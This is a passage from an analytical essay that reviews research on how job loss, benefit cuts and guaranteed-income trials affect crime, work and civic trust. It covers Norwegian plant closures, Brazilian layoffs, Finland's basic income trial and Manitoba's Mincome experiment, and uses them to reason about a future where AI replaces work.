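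*Work and Crime for Young People* (Lee, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that changes in employment caused the changes in offending. Among young American offenders, crimes committed for money fell before they started a job and did not fall further afterwards, and offending rose sharply before they left one. Some of them may have lost their jobs because they offended, or something else, such as a return to drugs, may have led to both the offending and the job loss.

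### What happened when programmes handed out jobs

Randomised programmes avoid this problem because chance decides who is offered work. The best-known result comes from Christopher Uggen's 2000 reanalysis of the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the late 1970s that gave jobs to people with criminal records. The jobs made no clear difference to reoffending overall. Participants aged 27 and over reoffended substantially less than people their age who weren't offered a place, but younger participants did not. This suggested that work can help people who are old enough to want to change.

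Uggen's result has not held up well. Nguyen, Thomas and Tostlebe (2023), in *Revisiting the relationship between age, employment, and recidivism*, reproduced it closely, but the difference between age groups was statistically significant only in the third year of follow-up, and small flaws in the experiment could have produced that difference. They found no such difference in three other American programmes, the most recent of which ran from 2004 to 2008.

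IZA World of Labor's *Do post-prison job opportunities reduce recidivism?* reports that several other programmes raised employment without doing much to reduce reoffending. This counts against the idea that any job will keep people from offending. It is weaker evidence about careers, because a temporary place on a scheme is very different from a job that someone has held for ten years, and former prisoners may not respond to work as Denise does.

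### Is it the pay, the hours or the people who rely on you?

If a job restrains people mainly because it pays, a good enough basic income should restrain them just as well. Skardhamar and Savolainen summarise a study of women on probation who used drugs. The women dealt drugs much less while they were working but committed other crimes about as often, as one would expect if wages replaced the income from dealing. However, the young offenders in Lee's study cut back on crimes for money before they started a job, so wages can't have been the whole reason.

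How well a job restrains people seems to depend on its quality, which doesn't fit the idea that jobs work by filling people's time. In *Post-prison Employment Quality and Future Criminal Justice Contact*, former prisoners who found work in low-quality industries seemed more likely to be arrested over the next few months than those who found no work. Those who found high-quality work were less likely to return to prison over the next two years, though not reliably less likely to be arrested. They may have stayed out of prison partly because the authorities treat people with good jobs more leniently.

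The third possibility is that people behave better when others rely on them. *Barriers and Limitations of Employment in Desistance*, a study of men leaving prison in New Zealand, lists the chance to "give back" as one way work might help. Skardhamar and Savolainen report that in a Dutch study of young offenders, those hired directly by an employer cut their offending more than those who came through an agency. An employer probably relies more on permanent staff than on temps. But permanent jobs also tend to pay better and offer more security, so the comparison can't show whether reliance, pay or security mattered.

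Filling time looks like the weakest explanation, but none of these studies separates the effect of pay from the effect of being needed. The difference matters for policy. If pay matters, losing paid work should cause little trouble as long as the abundance is shared. If being needed matters, people would want roles in which others depend on them, such as coaching a team or looking after an elderly neighbour, and these needn't be paid.

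None of the theories was written for a world without jobs, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations.

| Theory | Shared abundance | Concentrated abundance | Partial displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in conformity (Toby) | Less theft if people keep a good name and have something to aim for; trouble among the young if they don't | More resentment and theft, unless people fear losing their grant | More crime, especially where many displaced people live close together |
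| Four bonds (Hirschi) | Somewhat more crime, because people have less invested | More crime if people think the rules unfair, though fear of losing the grant works against this | More crime among people who lose both work and prospects |
| Turning points (Sampson and Laub) | Young offenders take longer to stop, unless marriage or other roles replace work | Much the same, unless the grant gives them something to protect | Offenders who can't find stable work take longer to stop |
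| What work supplies (Jahoda) | Listlessness, unless other activities give people structure and purpose | Listlessness and a loss of status | Resignation, worst among the poorest |
| Self-control (Gottfredson and Hirschi) | Little change | Little change | Little change overall; the unemployed come to resemble everyone else |

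## What happens to crime when people lose work or income?

Plant closures help researchers find out whether losing a job causes crime, because everyone at the plant is laid off regardless of their behavior. Researchers can compare these workers with similar workers at firms that stayed open, and check that the gap in offending between the two groups was steady before the closure. If the gap widens afterward, the closure is probably the reason. Mass layoffs at plants that stay open are almost as useful, although managers may still lay off the worst workers first.

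A cutoff date can also help show whether a change in benefits affects crime. Suppose a government starts reviewing disability payments only for people who turn 18 after a certain day in August. People who turn 18 just before and just after that day are alike in nearly every other way, so if the later group commits more crime, the review is the likely cause.

Most of these studies count people who were charged or prosecuted. They miss unsolved crimes, so the percentage changes are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

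### Losing work but keeping most of the income

The nearest thing to a test of shared abundance comes from Norway. During the period studied, unemployment benefit typically replaced about two-thirds of earnings for up to three years, and new jobs were easy to find. *The effect of plant closure on crime* (Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2009) followed 44,391 unmarried men aged 18 to 40 who had full-time jobs at the end of 1995. About a third of them worked in plants that shrank by more than 90% over the next five years, and the rest worked in plants that didn't shrink. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, the two groups had been in trouble with the law about equally often before 1995.

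Between 2000 and 2004, police charged 8% of the men from stable plants with at least one offence. Plant closure raised the share charged by 0.9 percentage points, or about nine more men in every 1,000. The 14% increase reported in the paper is the rise in the odds of being charged. The probability rose by about 11%.

These men's earnings, including unemployment and sickness benefits, were only about 0.4% lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they spent roughly a week less per year in full-time work. Property crime didn't rise, but serious traffic offences rose by 19%. The estimates for violence and for drink and drug offences were nearly as large, though less certain.

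The extra offending happened almost entirely on working days, which suggests that some of the men got into trouble because they were unoccupied during the day. Filling time may therefore matter more than the research on former offenders implied. The exception was violence, which rose on Saturdays. Married men showed no increase in offending, perhaps because their families kept them busy or gave them something to lose.

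In *Job Displacement and Crime*, the same team, Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, later found a different pattern for theft. They compared 83,974 men who left their plants during mass layoffs with 277,411 men whose plants had none. The first group had offended somewhat more to begin with, so the study measured how far the gap widened. In the year of the layoff, it widened by 3.8 men charged per 1,000, about 20% of the comparison group's yearly charge rate of 1.96%. The increase shrank in later years. Property crime rose by about 60%, but it was so rare among these men that this meant only one extra offender in 2,000.

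Earnings fell by about 6% in the year after the layoff, much more than in the earlier study, so lost pay might explain why theft rose in this one. But the earlier study counted offences committed up to nine years after a man lost his job, so it might have missed a brief rise in theft.

Charges for violence among these men were already about 22% higher in the year before the layoff. Norwegian workers usually get at least three months' notice, so worry about losing their jobs may be part of the cause. Some employers may also have chosen to dismiss men who were already in trouble with the police, but when Rege and colleagues excluded everyone charged in that earlier year, the estimated effect fell only from 20% to 16%. If worry does play a part, AI could affect the behaviour of people who still have jobs.

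### Losing both

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, studied Brazil, a country with far more violence and a thinner safety net. They looked at men aged 20 to 50 who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2012 and 2014. Each was matched with a man of the same age, pay band and length of service, in the same state and industry, at a firm of similar size that had no mass layoff.

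Courts opened criminal cases against 0.52% of the men in the year before they were laid off. Over the next four years, job loss raised the yearly rate by 0.12 percentage points, or 23%. That is 1.2 extra men prosecuted per 1,000 each year, or about 2.4 if the many court records without names follow the same pattern. Earnings from formal jobs fell by 40% on average. Crimes committed for money rose by 43%, and robbery nearly doubled. But homicide also rose by about a third, and so did offences that bring in no money, such as disobeying an official.

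| Study | What the men lost | Offenders per 1,000 without the loss | Extra offenders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rege and colleagues, plant closures | Work, but very little income | 80 over five years | 9 over five years |
| Rege and colleagues, mass layoffs | Work and a little income | About 20 a year in the comparison group | 3.8 in the first year |
| Britto and colleagues | Work and much of their income | 5.2 a year | 1.2 a year |

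The rows can't be used to rank countries, because the Norwegian studies count police charges and the Brazilian one counts court cases. But in all three, job loss added fewer than ten known offenders per 1,000 men. A 20% rise can matter a great deal to a police force even when nearly everyone behaves as before.

The effect in Brazil was largest among young men and people who had been in their jobs only a short time. It varied little with education, pay or the local murder rate. Both groups tend to have less savings and receive smaller severance payments, so running out of cash is a plausible explanation. They were also more likely to offend in the first place.

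Brazil's benefit rules allowed a sharper test. Someone who had claimed unemployment insurance after one layoff could claim again only if the next layoff came at least 16 months later. Britto and colleagues compared 270,880 cases of men who lost their jobs within 60 days either side of that limit. Those who just qualified could draw about 80% of their old pay for three to five months. They were 21% less likely to be prosecuted in the first six months than those who just missed out, which was enough to cancel out the usual rise in prosecutions after a job loss. The result is shaky, since a difference this large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. It is stronger for men under 30, whose prosecutions fell by 30%, while older men showed no clear change.

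The benefit of the payments disappeared as soon as they stopped. Among men who had used up their full five months of payments, arrests in the act of committing a crime rose by 36% compared with similar men who had stayed in work.

These payments gave the state almost no economic leverage over how the men behaved. Recipients didn't have to look for work, and they kept the money even if the police arrested them, so fear of losing the benefit can't explain why they committed fewer crimes. Lack of free time can't explain it either, because men who qualified stayed unemployed longer than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that they could pay the rent. This is encouraging for shared abundance, though a few months of benefits is very different from an income for life.

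Adult sons living with a parent who was laid off were also 18% more likely to face prosecution. The sons' own employment and job prospects hadn't changed, so the theory that people behave because of what they could lose doesn't explain this well. A shortage of money at home, or the strain of living with an anxious parent, explains it better.

Research from Colombia also suggests that people who lose their jobs turn to crime because they are short of cash. *Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) followed 457,096 workers at 11,739 firms in Medellín and compared those whose firms had mass layoffs in 2010 with those whose firms did not. About 0.19% of the sample had an arrest on record. After a mass layoff, workers earned less for at least five years, and they and their young relatives were more likely to be arrested. The effects were strongest for property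 crime and among younger men.

The effect was weaker where a banking reform had made it easier to borrow. A loan has to be repaid, so it doesn't make a family richer in the long run, but it does get them through a few bad months. Some of the men therefore seem to have turned to crime to cover a temporary loss of income. Medellín also had gangs that sought out idle young men and paid them well, which would make a layoff more likely to lead to crime there than in Oslo.

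The Danish evidence fits this explanation less well. *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2020) studied long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 1994. The working-paper version (Bennett, 2018) reports that unemployment benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime. But crime jumped when benefits ran out, as in Brazil. It was also lower when recipients had to take part in training or look for work ("active" benefits) than when they simply received the money ("passive" benefits).

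That difference could come from supervision, from having somewhere to go, or from the threat of losing the payment. In a 2005–06 trial, Danish officials gave randomly chosen unemployed people a more intensive programme of this kind. Andersen's *Unemployment and crime* used the trial to study offending. Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix (2025) review this research in *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization* and judge such programmes promising. But an intensive programme changes people's time, supervision and obligations at once, so a good result wouldn't show which of them mattered.

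### Losing income without losing a job

In the United States, poor families with a disabled child can receive a monthly payment called Supplemental Security Income. A law passed in August 1996 required officials to reassess recipients at 18 under the stricter adult rules, and many lost the payment. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared young people who turned 18 just after the law took effect with those who turned 18 just before and mostly avoided the review.

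Over the next two decades, losing the payment increased the number of criminal charges by 20%. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60%, as did the yearly chance of being in prison. Some of the young people found steady work instead, but twice as many were charged with a money-making offence. The loss of income is the obvious cause here, because they had not been dismissed from a job or lost their daily routine, although many would have lost public health insurance too.

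A first conviction makes it harder to get a job, which may be why losing a payment still affected these young people's offending twenty years later, while the Brazilian men who received benefits behaved better only until the money stopped. A badly timed gap in income could therefore do lasting damage even if abundance arrived later.

In October 1996 Britain replaced unemployment benefit with Jobseeker's Allowance, which demanded more evidence of job-hunting and penalised people who didn't provide it. *Crime and benefit sanctions* (Machin and Marie, 2006) compared areas that the change affected more with areas that it affected less. Crime rose more in the more affected areas, where more people had also stopped claiming without moving into work, training or another benefit. The study compares places, so it can't prove that the people who stopped claiming committed the extra crimes. But it shows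 how economic leverage might backfire. The threat of losing a benefit may push some people to look for work, but the state can't use that threat on people whose benefit it has already stopped.

People with criminal records seem especially sensitive to benefit cuts. Britto and colleagues cite two American studies in which cuts to food stamps and other welfare increased reoffending. In another study they cite, 10% higher unemployment benefits reduced reoffending by 5.4% over the nine months after a job loss.

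### What summer jobs can and can't explain

Job schemes test the reverse, whether giving people work reduces crime, and they have worked better with teenagers than with former prisoners. Heller (2014), in *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth*, studied 1,634 high-school students from violent neighbourhoods in Chicago. A lottery decided who was offered an eight-week part-time job at the minimum wage. Over 16 months, the programme led to about four fewer arrests for violence per 100 young people, a fall of 43%.

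Most of the fall came after the eight weeks ended. By then the students no longer had the wages or working hours, so neither can be the main explanation, unless the summer's earnings lasted a very long time. Half of those offered a place spent ten of their 25 paid hours each week in classes on handling emotions and conflict instead of at work, and they did about as well as the other half. So the work itself may not have been essential either.

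Every participant also had an adult mentor. The students may have learned to take criticism from a boss without losing their temper, or it may have helped to have an adult outside the family who expected them to turn up. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group had only a job or only a mentor.

Studies in other places have found similar results. Heller (2022), in *When scale and replication work*, reports new experiments in Chicago and Philadelphia in which summer jobs again reduced young people's involvement with the criminal justice system, and those at greatest risk benefited most. Gelber, Isen and Kessler (2016), in *The Effects of Youth Employment*, found that winners of New York's summer job lottery were less likely to go to prison than applicants who lost, even though the winners earned slightly less over the following three years.

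The New York result is hard to reconcile with the idea that jobs restrain young people by giving them a career to protect. This is encouraging for a world without careers, because a city could still give teenagers a mentor and a task that other people care about. It is unclear whether they would come without the wage, particularly if their families were already financially comfortable.

### From one layoff to a whole society

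To estimate how much crime would rise if AI put everyone out of work, the simplest method is to multiply the effect of one layoff by the number of people laid off. Rege and colleagues assume that 50,000 of the 500,000 young men in Norway's workforce are laid off each year, and calculate that this adds about 800 to the 84,000 people whom the police charge annually, an increase of 1%. If all 500,000 were laid off in the same year, and each layoff raised the chance of being charged in the first year by 0.38 percentage points, the police would charge 1,900 more people that year, or about 2% of the national total.

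That is probably too low, because most of the men in the study soon found other jobs. At the end of the year, the layoffs had reduced the share in full-time work by only 33 percentage points. If the men without full-time work accounted for all the extra crime, their chance of being charged rose by 0.38 ÷ 0.33, or about 1.15 percentage points. For all 500,000 men, that would mean roughly 5,800 more people charged, or 7% of the national total. This is a rough guide at best, because Rege and colleagues warn against treating unemployment as the only way that layoffs cause crime, but an increase of that size would be far from a collapse of social order.

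Studies of whole regions suggest that unemployment raises crime by more than its effect on the people who lose their jobs would predict. Rege and colleagues cite two American studies in which a one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate increased property crime by 4–6%. If one extra worker in 100 lost a job and became 60% more likely to steal, as in Norway, total theft would rise by only 0.6%, assuming those workers had been stealing about as often as everyone else. The regional estimates are seven to ten times larger.

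Crime may spread between people, as Toby thought, with one unemployed thief recruiting another. A slump also hurts people whom layoff studies omit, such as school-leavers who can't find a first job. Rege and colleagues cite evidence that people who leave school during a recession are more likely to become persistent offenders, which matters if AI closes off entry-level work first. But slumps also bring other changes, such as smaller police budgets, and the regional studies may not have accounted for all of them.

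The Brazilian data only slightly support the idea that crime spreads among colleagues. When a layoff put more young or low-paid men out of work together, the effect on crime per person was a little larger, but the difference could have been due to chance. Regional estimates also vary widely. Bennett and Ouazad's *Relationship between job displacement and crime* reports that the economist Steven Levitt concluded that the state of the economy couldn't explain changes in American crime rates in the 1990s.

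Joblessness could also be easier to bear when it is shared, because people may feel less ashamed of being out of work if their neighbours are too. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain reported better wellbeing when more people around them, including their own partners, were also out of work. If shame and stress cause some of the extra violence after layoffs, that extra violence might be lower per person when AI takes everyone's job.

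Layoff studies compare people who lost their jobs with people who still have a weekday routine, so they can't show what happens when a whole town loses that routine. A laid-off Norwegian still lives among people who work. His friends are busy during the day, his children see other adults with jobs, and the football club still has members who can pay their dues.

The United States came closer to mass joblessness in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Unemployment averaged 8.1% that year, up from 3.7% in 2019, and reached nearly 15% in April. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from the spring until the end of July, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. Based on the regional estimates above, property crime should have risen by roughly a fifth. By the FBI's estimates, it fell by about 8%, while murders rose by almost 30%.

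Schleimer, Pear and colleagues (2022) found in *Unemployment and Crime in US Cities During the Coronavirus Pandemic* that larger rises in unemployment went with more gun violence and homicide across 16 cities, but not clearly with other crimes. This gives some support to the possibility that the payments prevented theft but that idleness and stress still led to violence.

Too much else changed in 2020 to be confident about how unemployment affected crime. Burglars had fewer empty houses to target, and shoplifters had fewer open shops. Schools and youth programmes closed, Americans bought guns in record numbers, and a police officer's murder of George Floyd in May led to mass protests and changes in policing. Any of these could have affected violence more than unemployment did. Most people who were out of work in April 2020 also expected their employers to call them back, so they still had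 a job to lose.

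## What have basic income trials and windfalls shown?

Basic income trials give people money and usually require nothing in return, so they can show how people behave when nobody can stop their income to punish them. Nearly all of them have tested a guaranteed income, which is regular cash without work conditions for a selected group, usually people on low incomes. A basic income in the strict sense goes to everyone, and hardly anywhere has tried one.

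Windfalls, such as lottery prizes and shares of oil or casino profits, provide further evidence. Some are much larger than any trial payment, and others have continued for decades.

### Crime in Finland's trial

The best evidence on crime comes from Finland. In December 2016 its benefits agency randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving flat-rate benefits. For the next two years each received €560 a month, tax-free, whether or not they found work, and they no longer had to look for a job. The law required them to take part, so the group wasn't limited to keen volunteers. The other 173,222 people stayed on the ordinary system, under which jobseekers agree a plan with a counsellor, typically report back every three months, and can lose their benefit if they ignore the plan.

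Aaltonen and colleagues linked both groups to police and court records. These were people who often got into trouble. During the trial, the police suspected 20.5% of the control group of at least one offence, most often a traffic offence. The share was 0.5 percentage points higher among those who received the basic income, with a standard error of 0.83 points. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary if the agency had happened to draw different names. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

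$0.51 \pm 1.96 \times 0.83 = 0.51 \pm 1.63$

The true effect therefore probably lies between a fall of 1.1 percentage points and a rise of 2.1. Dividing by 20.5 gives a range from about 5% fewer suspects to about 10% more. Plant closures in Norway raised the share of men charged by about 11%, so the trial narrowly rules out a rise that large.

The overall figure depends heavily on offences like speeding, which people don't commit for money. For property crime the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but only 4.4% of the control group were suspects, so the same calculation gives a range from 19% fewer to 18% more. For violence the range is from 18% fewer to 31% more. The trial is good evidence that offending as a whole changed little, but it could have missed a moderate change in theft or violence.

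Aaltonen and colleagues also looked for effects in particular groups. In the control group, police suspected more than 40% of previous offenders of a crime, compared with 10% of those with no record, but the basic income made no clear difference to either figure. It also had no clear effect among men or younger people, or on how many people ended up in court or how often the police detained someone for being drunk or causing a disturbance. Recipients were about as likely as the control group to be victims of crime. No difference between the two groups emerged in the two years after the payments stopped.

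### Was it only a test of paperwork?

Most recipients in Finland's trial didn't become much richer, because the basic income largely replaced benefits they would have received anyway. In *Universal Basic Income Reduces Crime*, Santens therefore argues that the trial tested the effect of reducing paperwork rather than poverty. He compares drawing conclusions about poverty from it to paying workers by direct deposit instead of by cheque, then concluding that higher wages don't reduce crime. Santens runs a foundation that campaigns for basic income. He was replying to a social media post, endorsed by Elon Musk, that used the Finnish result to blame crime on low intelligence and poor self-control.

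Recipients' disposable income was about €1,500 a year higher than the control group's, a gain of roughly 10%, so Santens goes too far when he says their material circumstances didn't change. Most of the benefit went to people who found work, since they kept the whole payment on top of their wages. Aaltonen and colleagues used each person's background to predict who would work. Those least likely to work gained up to €1,000 a year, and those most likely to work gained between €2,500 and €4,000. The effect on crime was close to zero in both groups, but the groups were too small for this to be more than suggestive.

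The small change in incomes is useful for studying economic leverage, because the ideal test would remove the power to withhold people's money without changing how much they receive. This is nearly what happened to recipients who stayed unemployed, whose payments no longer depended on conduct such as looking for work. If the threat of losing benefits had been deterring many of these people from crime, offending should have risen when the threat disappeared. It rose by about 10% at most, and perhaps not at all.

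However, the benefits office never had much control over crime. Its conditions concerned job-hunting, so someone could commit theft without breaking their employment plan. An interview every three months also takes up far less time than the Danish training programmes that seemed to reduce offending. Basic income also kept one penalty for crime, since the authorities suspended payments to anyone who went to prison.

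The trial also didn't take away anyone's job. Recipients were already out of work, but they could still hope to find a job, and a criminal record might keep them from getting one. The payment was only about 30% of the median income, and recipients knew it would end after two years. So the trial removed some of the state's leverage over the unemployed but left employers' leverage unchanged.

The result also does not show that poor self-control causes crime, contrary to the post's claim. Self-control theory predicts that a basic income would make little difference, but so does the theory that people steal when they run out of money, because the Finnish control group already had benefits to live on and could get help with the rent. The young Americans who faced more criminal charges after losing disability payments often had much less to fall back on. Preventing destitution may reduce crime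 even if giving people a little more than they need to get by does not.

### A whole town in Manitoba

While the Finnish recipients were scattered among people who got nothing, a Canadian experiment in the 1970s called Mincome offered a guaranteed income to everyone in Dauphin, a Manitoba town of about 9,000 people, and the farming district around it. From December 1974 to the end of 1977, a family of four with no earnings could receive C$19,500 a year in 2014 money, about half the median household income. The payment shrank by 50 cents for every dollar the family earned. At least 18% of residents received a payment at some point.

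In *The Impact of an Experimental Guaranteed Income on Crime and Violence* (2020), Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons compared crime rates in Dauphin with those in the other medium-sized towns in Manitoba and Saskatchewan between 1972 and 1980. As in the layoff studies, they measured how much the gap changed, in this case while the payments lasted. They adjusted for local changes in income, age and education.

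The estimated effects were large. Dauphin had 1,438 fewer offences per 100,000 people than expected, compared with an average of about 8,150 over the whole period. The property crime rate was 726 lower, compared with an average of about 4,260, and the violent crime rate was 346 lower, compared with an average of about 600. In a town of Dauphin's size, that is roughly 130 fewer offences a year, about 30 of them violent.

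The main weakness is that only one town received the payments. If a new police chief had arrived in 1975, or a few violent men had moved away, the resulting drop would have looked like an effect of Mincome. Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons found no similar drop when they pretended that the programme had run from 1978 to 1980, and comparing Dauphin with a weighted mix of the most similar towns gave much the same result as their main comparison. These checks make some other explanations less likely, but they can't rule out a local event that coincided with the payments.

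With only 15 towns, luck is also hard to rule out. If Mincome had done nothing, Dauphin would still have had a one in 15 chance of showing the biggest drop. The paper's margins of error imply much greater certainty. For violent crime, the standard error amounts to fewer than three offences a year in a town of Dauphin's size, but a count of around 50 offences normally varies by about seven from one year to the next through chance alone.

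Violent crime fell by about half, which is also puzzling because only about a fifth of residents received any money. Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons suggest that being able to claim the money may have mattered, as well as receiving it. Most of the violent offences were assaults, and Canada's statistics agency reported at the time that most assaults happened within the family. A woman who left her husband could claim Mincome in her own right, so a husband may have had reason to treat his wife better even if their household received no money. The crime figures don't separate domestic assaults from others, so they can't confirm this. But in a separate survey, married women in the programme reported less financial stress and fewer disagreements with their husbands.

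If this explanation is right, taking away economic leverage made Dauphin more orderly. Some people use leverage to get away with breaking rules, as when a man hits a wife who can't afford to leave. A basic income paid to individuals might help these women more than Mincome did, because they would have their own money before deciding whether to leave.

Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons report that a preliminary analysis of other guaranteed income trials from the period, in Seattle and Denver, found little effect on crime. Supporters also cite a 2008 pilot in the Namibian village of Otjivero, where recorded crime fell by 42%, but the organisers had no comparison village, so nobody knows how much crime would have fallen without the payments.

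### Cash for people leaving jail or prison

Money may matter more to people who have almost none. People leaving prison in Florida typically receive $50, a fare home and a change of clothes. In Gainesville, a local organisation gave 115 people with felony convictions $1,000 in the first month and $600 a month for the next eleven. All of them had recently left jail or prison, or had just started probation.

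Couloute, Tandon and colleagues (2025), in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*, compared the recipients with 134 similar people who weren't offered the payments. Over roughly 18 months, 27.8% of the recipients reoffended, against 40.3% of the control group. At the control group's rate, about 46 recipients would have reoffended, rather than 32. The researchers counted new arrests, convictions and returns to custody, but not breaches of probation that involved no new charge.

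Couloute and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction in the odds of reoffending, but their own figures give a reduction of about 43%. The odds were 0.278 ÷ 0.722 = 0.39 for recipients and 0.403 ÷ 0.597 = 0.68 for the control group. The 12 appears to be a mislabeled difference in percentage points, because the model reproduces both raw percentages almost exactly if its coefficients are changes in probability. On that reading, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points. If two more recipients had reoffended, the result would no longer have been statistically significant.

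The two groups also differed from the start. Men made up 89% of the control group but only 77% of the recipients, and men reoffend more often than women. The recipients also had higher household incomes, felt less stressed and had more hope for the future before the payments could have made much difference. The analysis of reoffending didn't adjust for these differences. Couloute and colleagues also advise caution because the criminal records were incomplete.

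Interviews with recipients make the result more believable. One, Cliff, was spending part of the money on lessons for a commercial driving licence, and said he would otherwise have gone back to selling drugs. Another, Patricia, thought that without the money she might have been in jail for stealing. People who have just received a year of payments have some reason to praise them, but these accounts fit the evidence from Brazil and Colombia that people turn to crime when they run out of cash.

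More evidence may come from a study that gives monthly cash to people leaving prisons in Nebraska. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah lists Stacia West, one of the Gainesville researchers, as the study's head. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), a review by an organisation that campaigns for guaranteed income, argues that cash helps most during transitions such as leaving prison. If so, that would help explain why a steady payment to people with secure benefits did so little in Finland.

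### Do people with a guaranteed income still work?

Some people would keep their jobs even if they could afford to lose them, and a manager's authority in a rich society might depend on how many did. The largest American trial with detailed results gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payments raised recipients' household income by roughly 40% from an average of about $29,900 a year.

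Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked somewhat less. In their January 2026 revision, the share of recipients in the labour force was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, about twice the reduction they had first reported. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and so did their partners. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and didn't spend noticeably more on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

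The trial also tests Van Parijs's argument that a basic income increases workers' bargaining power. Recipients applied for fewer positions and stayed out of work for longer between jobs, so they seem to have felt less pressure to accept an offer. But they didn't end up with better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out all but tiny improvements in working conditions, and any increase in hourly wages of more than 58 cents. This counts against the argument but is far from refuting it. An employer in Dallas had no reason to improve an offer when only one applicant in many thousands received the payments, but might have to if every applicant did.

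Smaller American trials have had slightly different results. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), the economists Corinth and Mayhew reviewed 122 pilots run between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials that published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those trials had 500 or more recipients, and many pilots paid less than $1,000 a month or lasted only a short time, so this average is a poor guide to how people would respond to a large, lasting income.

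Germany's pilot is useful because most of its participants had jobs they could have given up. A charity gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers compared them with about 1,600 others. The recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group. They reported being more satisfied with their lives and spent more time with other people. The payments were generous but temporary, and anyone who gave up a career would have needed a new one when they ended in 2024.

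In poorer countries, cash often helps people work more. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that recipients worked more on average, ate better and owned more. Their 2026 version found no evidence that cash made people "dependent". Cash has also done less for health in rich countries. Penn LDI (2026) reports that it has saved many lives in dozens of poorer countries but seems to have brought only modest health gains in the United States.

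The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. After two years, they were working about as much as people in villages without payments, but some had moved from wage work to running small businesses. In other villages the charity promised the same daily amount for only two years, and people there started fewer businesses. Both groups had received the same sum by then, so the difference must have come from what they expected to receive later.

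The trials show that people with a modest secure income mostly keep working while there is work to do, but not what they would do if nobody wanted their labour. A Kenyan who opens a shop no longer has to please an employer but still has to please customers, and few people would need to buy from a neighbour if machines supplied the goods.

### Trust, politics and civic life

The American trial gives no sign that extra income makes people lose interest in public affairs, which could harm a society even if it stayed free of crime. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that $1,000 a month had no effect on political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the researchers could rule out an increase in turnout as large as that difference would suggest.

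There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, for individuals and for society. Some felt more strongly that people should have to work to get help from government programmes. This should reassure people who fear that free money would destroy the work ethic, although these recipients knew they would need to live on their wages again. The other changes were small. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients thought a little better of their state's governor and rated other racial groups about 2 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers' explanation is that people in a good mood tend to think better of everyone.

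In Finland, however, recipients trusted politicians and other people more than the control group did, according to a phone survey by the benefits agency near the end of the trial. The survey is weak evidence, because only about 31% of the recipients and 20% of the control group answered it. People who felt grateful for the basic income may have been more willing to respond.

The Finnish recipients also seem to have voted more. *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout* (2024) considers two possible reasons. The money could make it easier to take part in politics, or the removal of conditions could change how people think about the government. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the evidence favoured the second explanation, and recipients had more trust in politics and more confidence that they could influence it.

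The American results may have differed because charities paid the money, so recipients had little reason to change their minds about the government. In Finland the state paid, and it stopped checking whether recipients were looking for work. If this made people trust the state more, a government that gave up some economic leverage over its citizens might get more willing cooperation. But the two trials differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by having a government and a charity make identical payments in the same place.

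### Windfalls that are larger or last longer

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, in recent years typically between $1,000 and $2,000. In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) used police incident reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, to measure how crime changes after the payment (ISER, *PFD study shows little impact on crime*, 2019). Incidents involving alcohol or drugs rose by 14% the day after payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime didn't change.

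Neither effect is large over a whole year, since a 10% rise that lasts four weeks adds only about 0.8% to the annual total. Dorsett notes that the exact payment date is close to random, so it is reasonable to attribute the change to the money. But comparing the weeks before and after payday can't show how Alaskans would behave without a dividend, because they know all year that it is coming. Aaltonen and colleagues also cite evidence that the dividend reduces child abuse, an effect that police reports from one city could easily miss.

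*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and finds that the state's dividend had no effect on overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held steady partly because residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs and makes up for anyone who decides to work less. A similar payment might not create jobs this way if machines did most of the extra work.

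The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits among its members in 1996. Researchers were already following the mental health of Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area, so they could see how the children changed once some families had more money. Akee and colleagues reported in 2010 that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made them 22% less likely to commit a minor offence at 16 or 17. Their parents didn't work noticeably less, and the researchers thought better parenting was a likely reason for the improvement.

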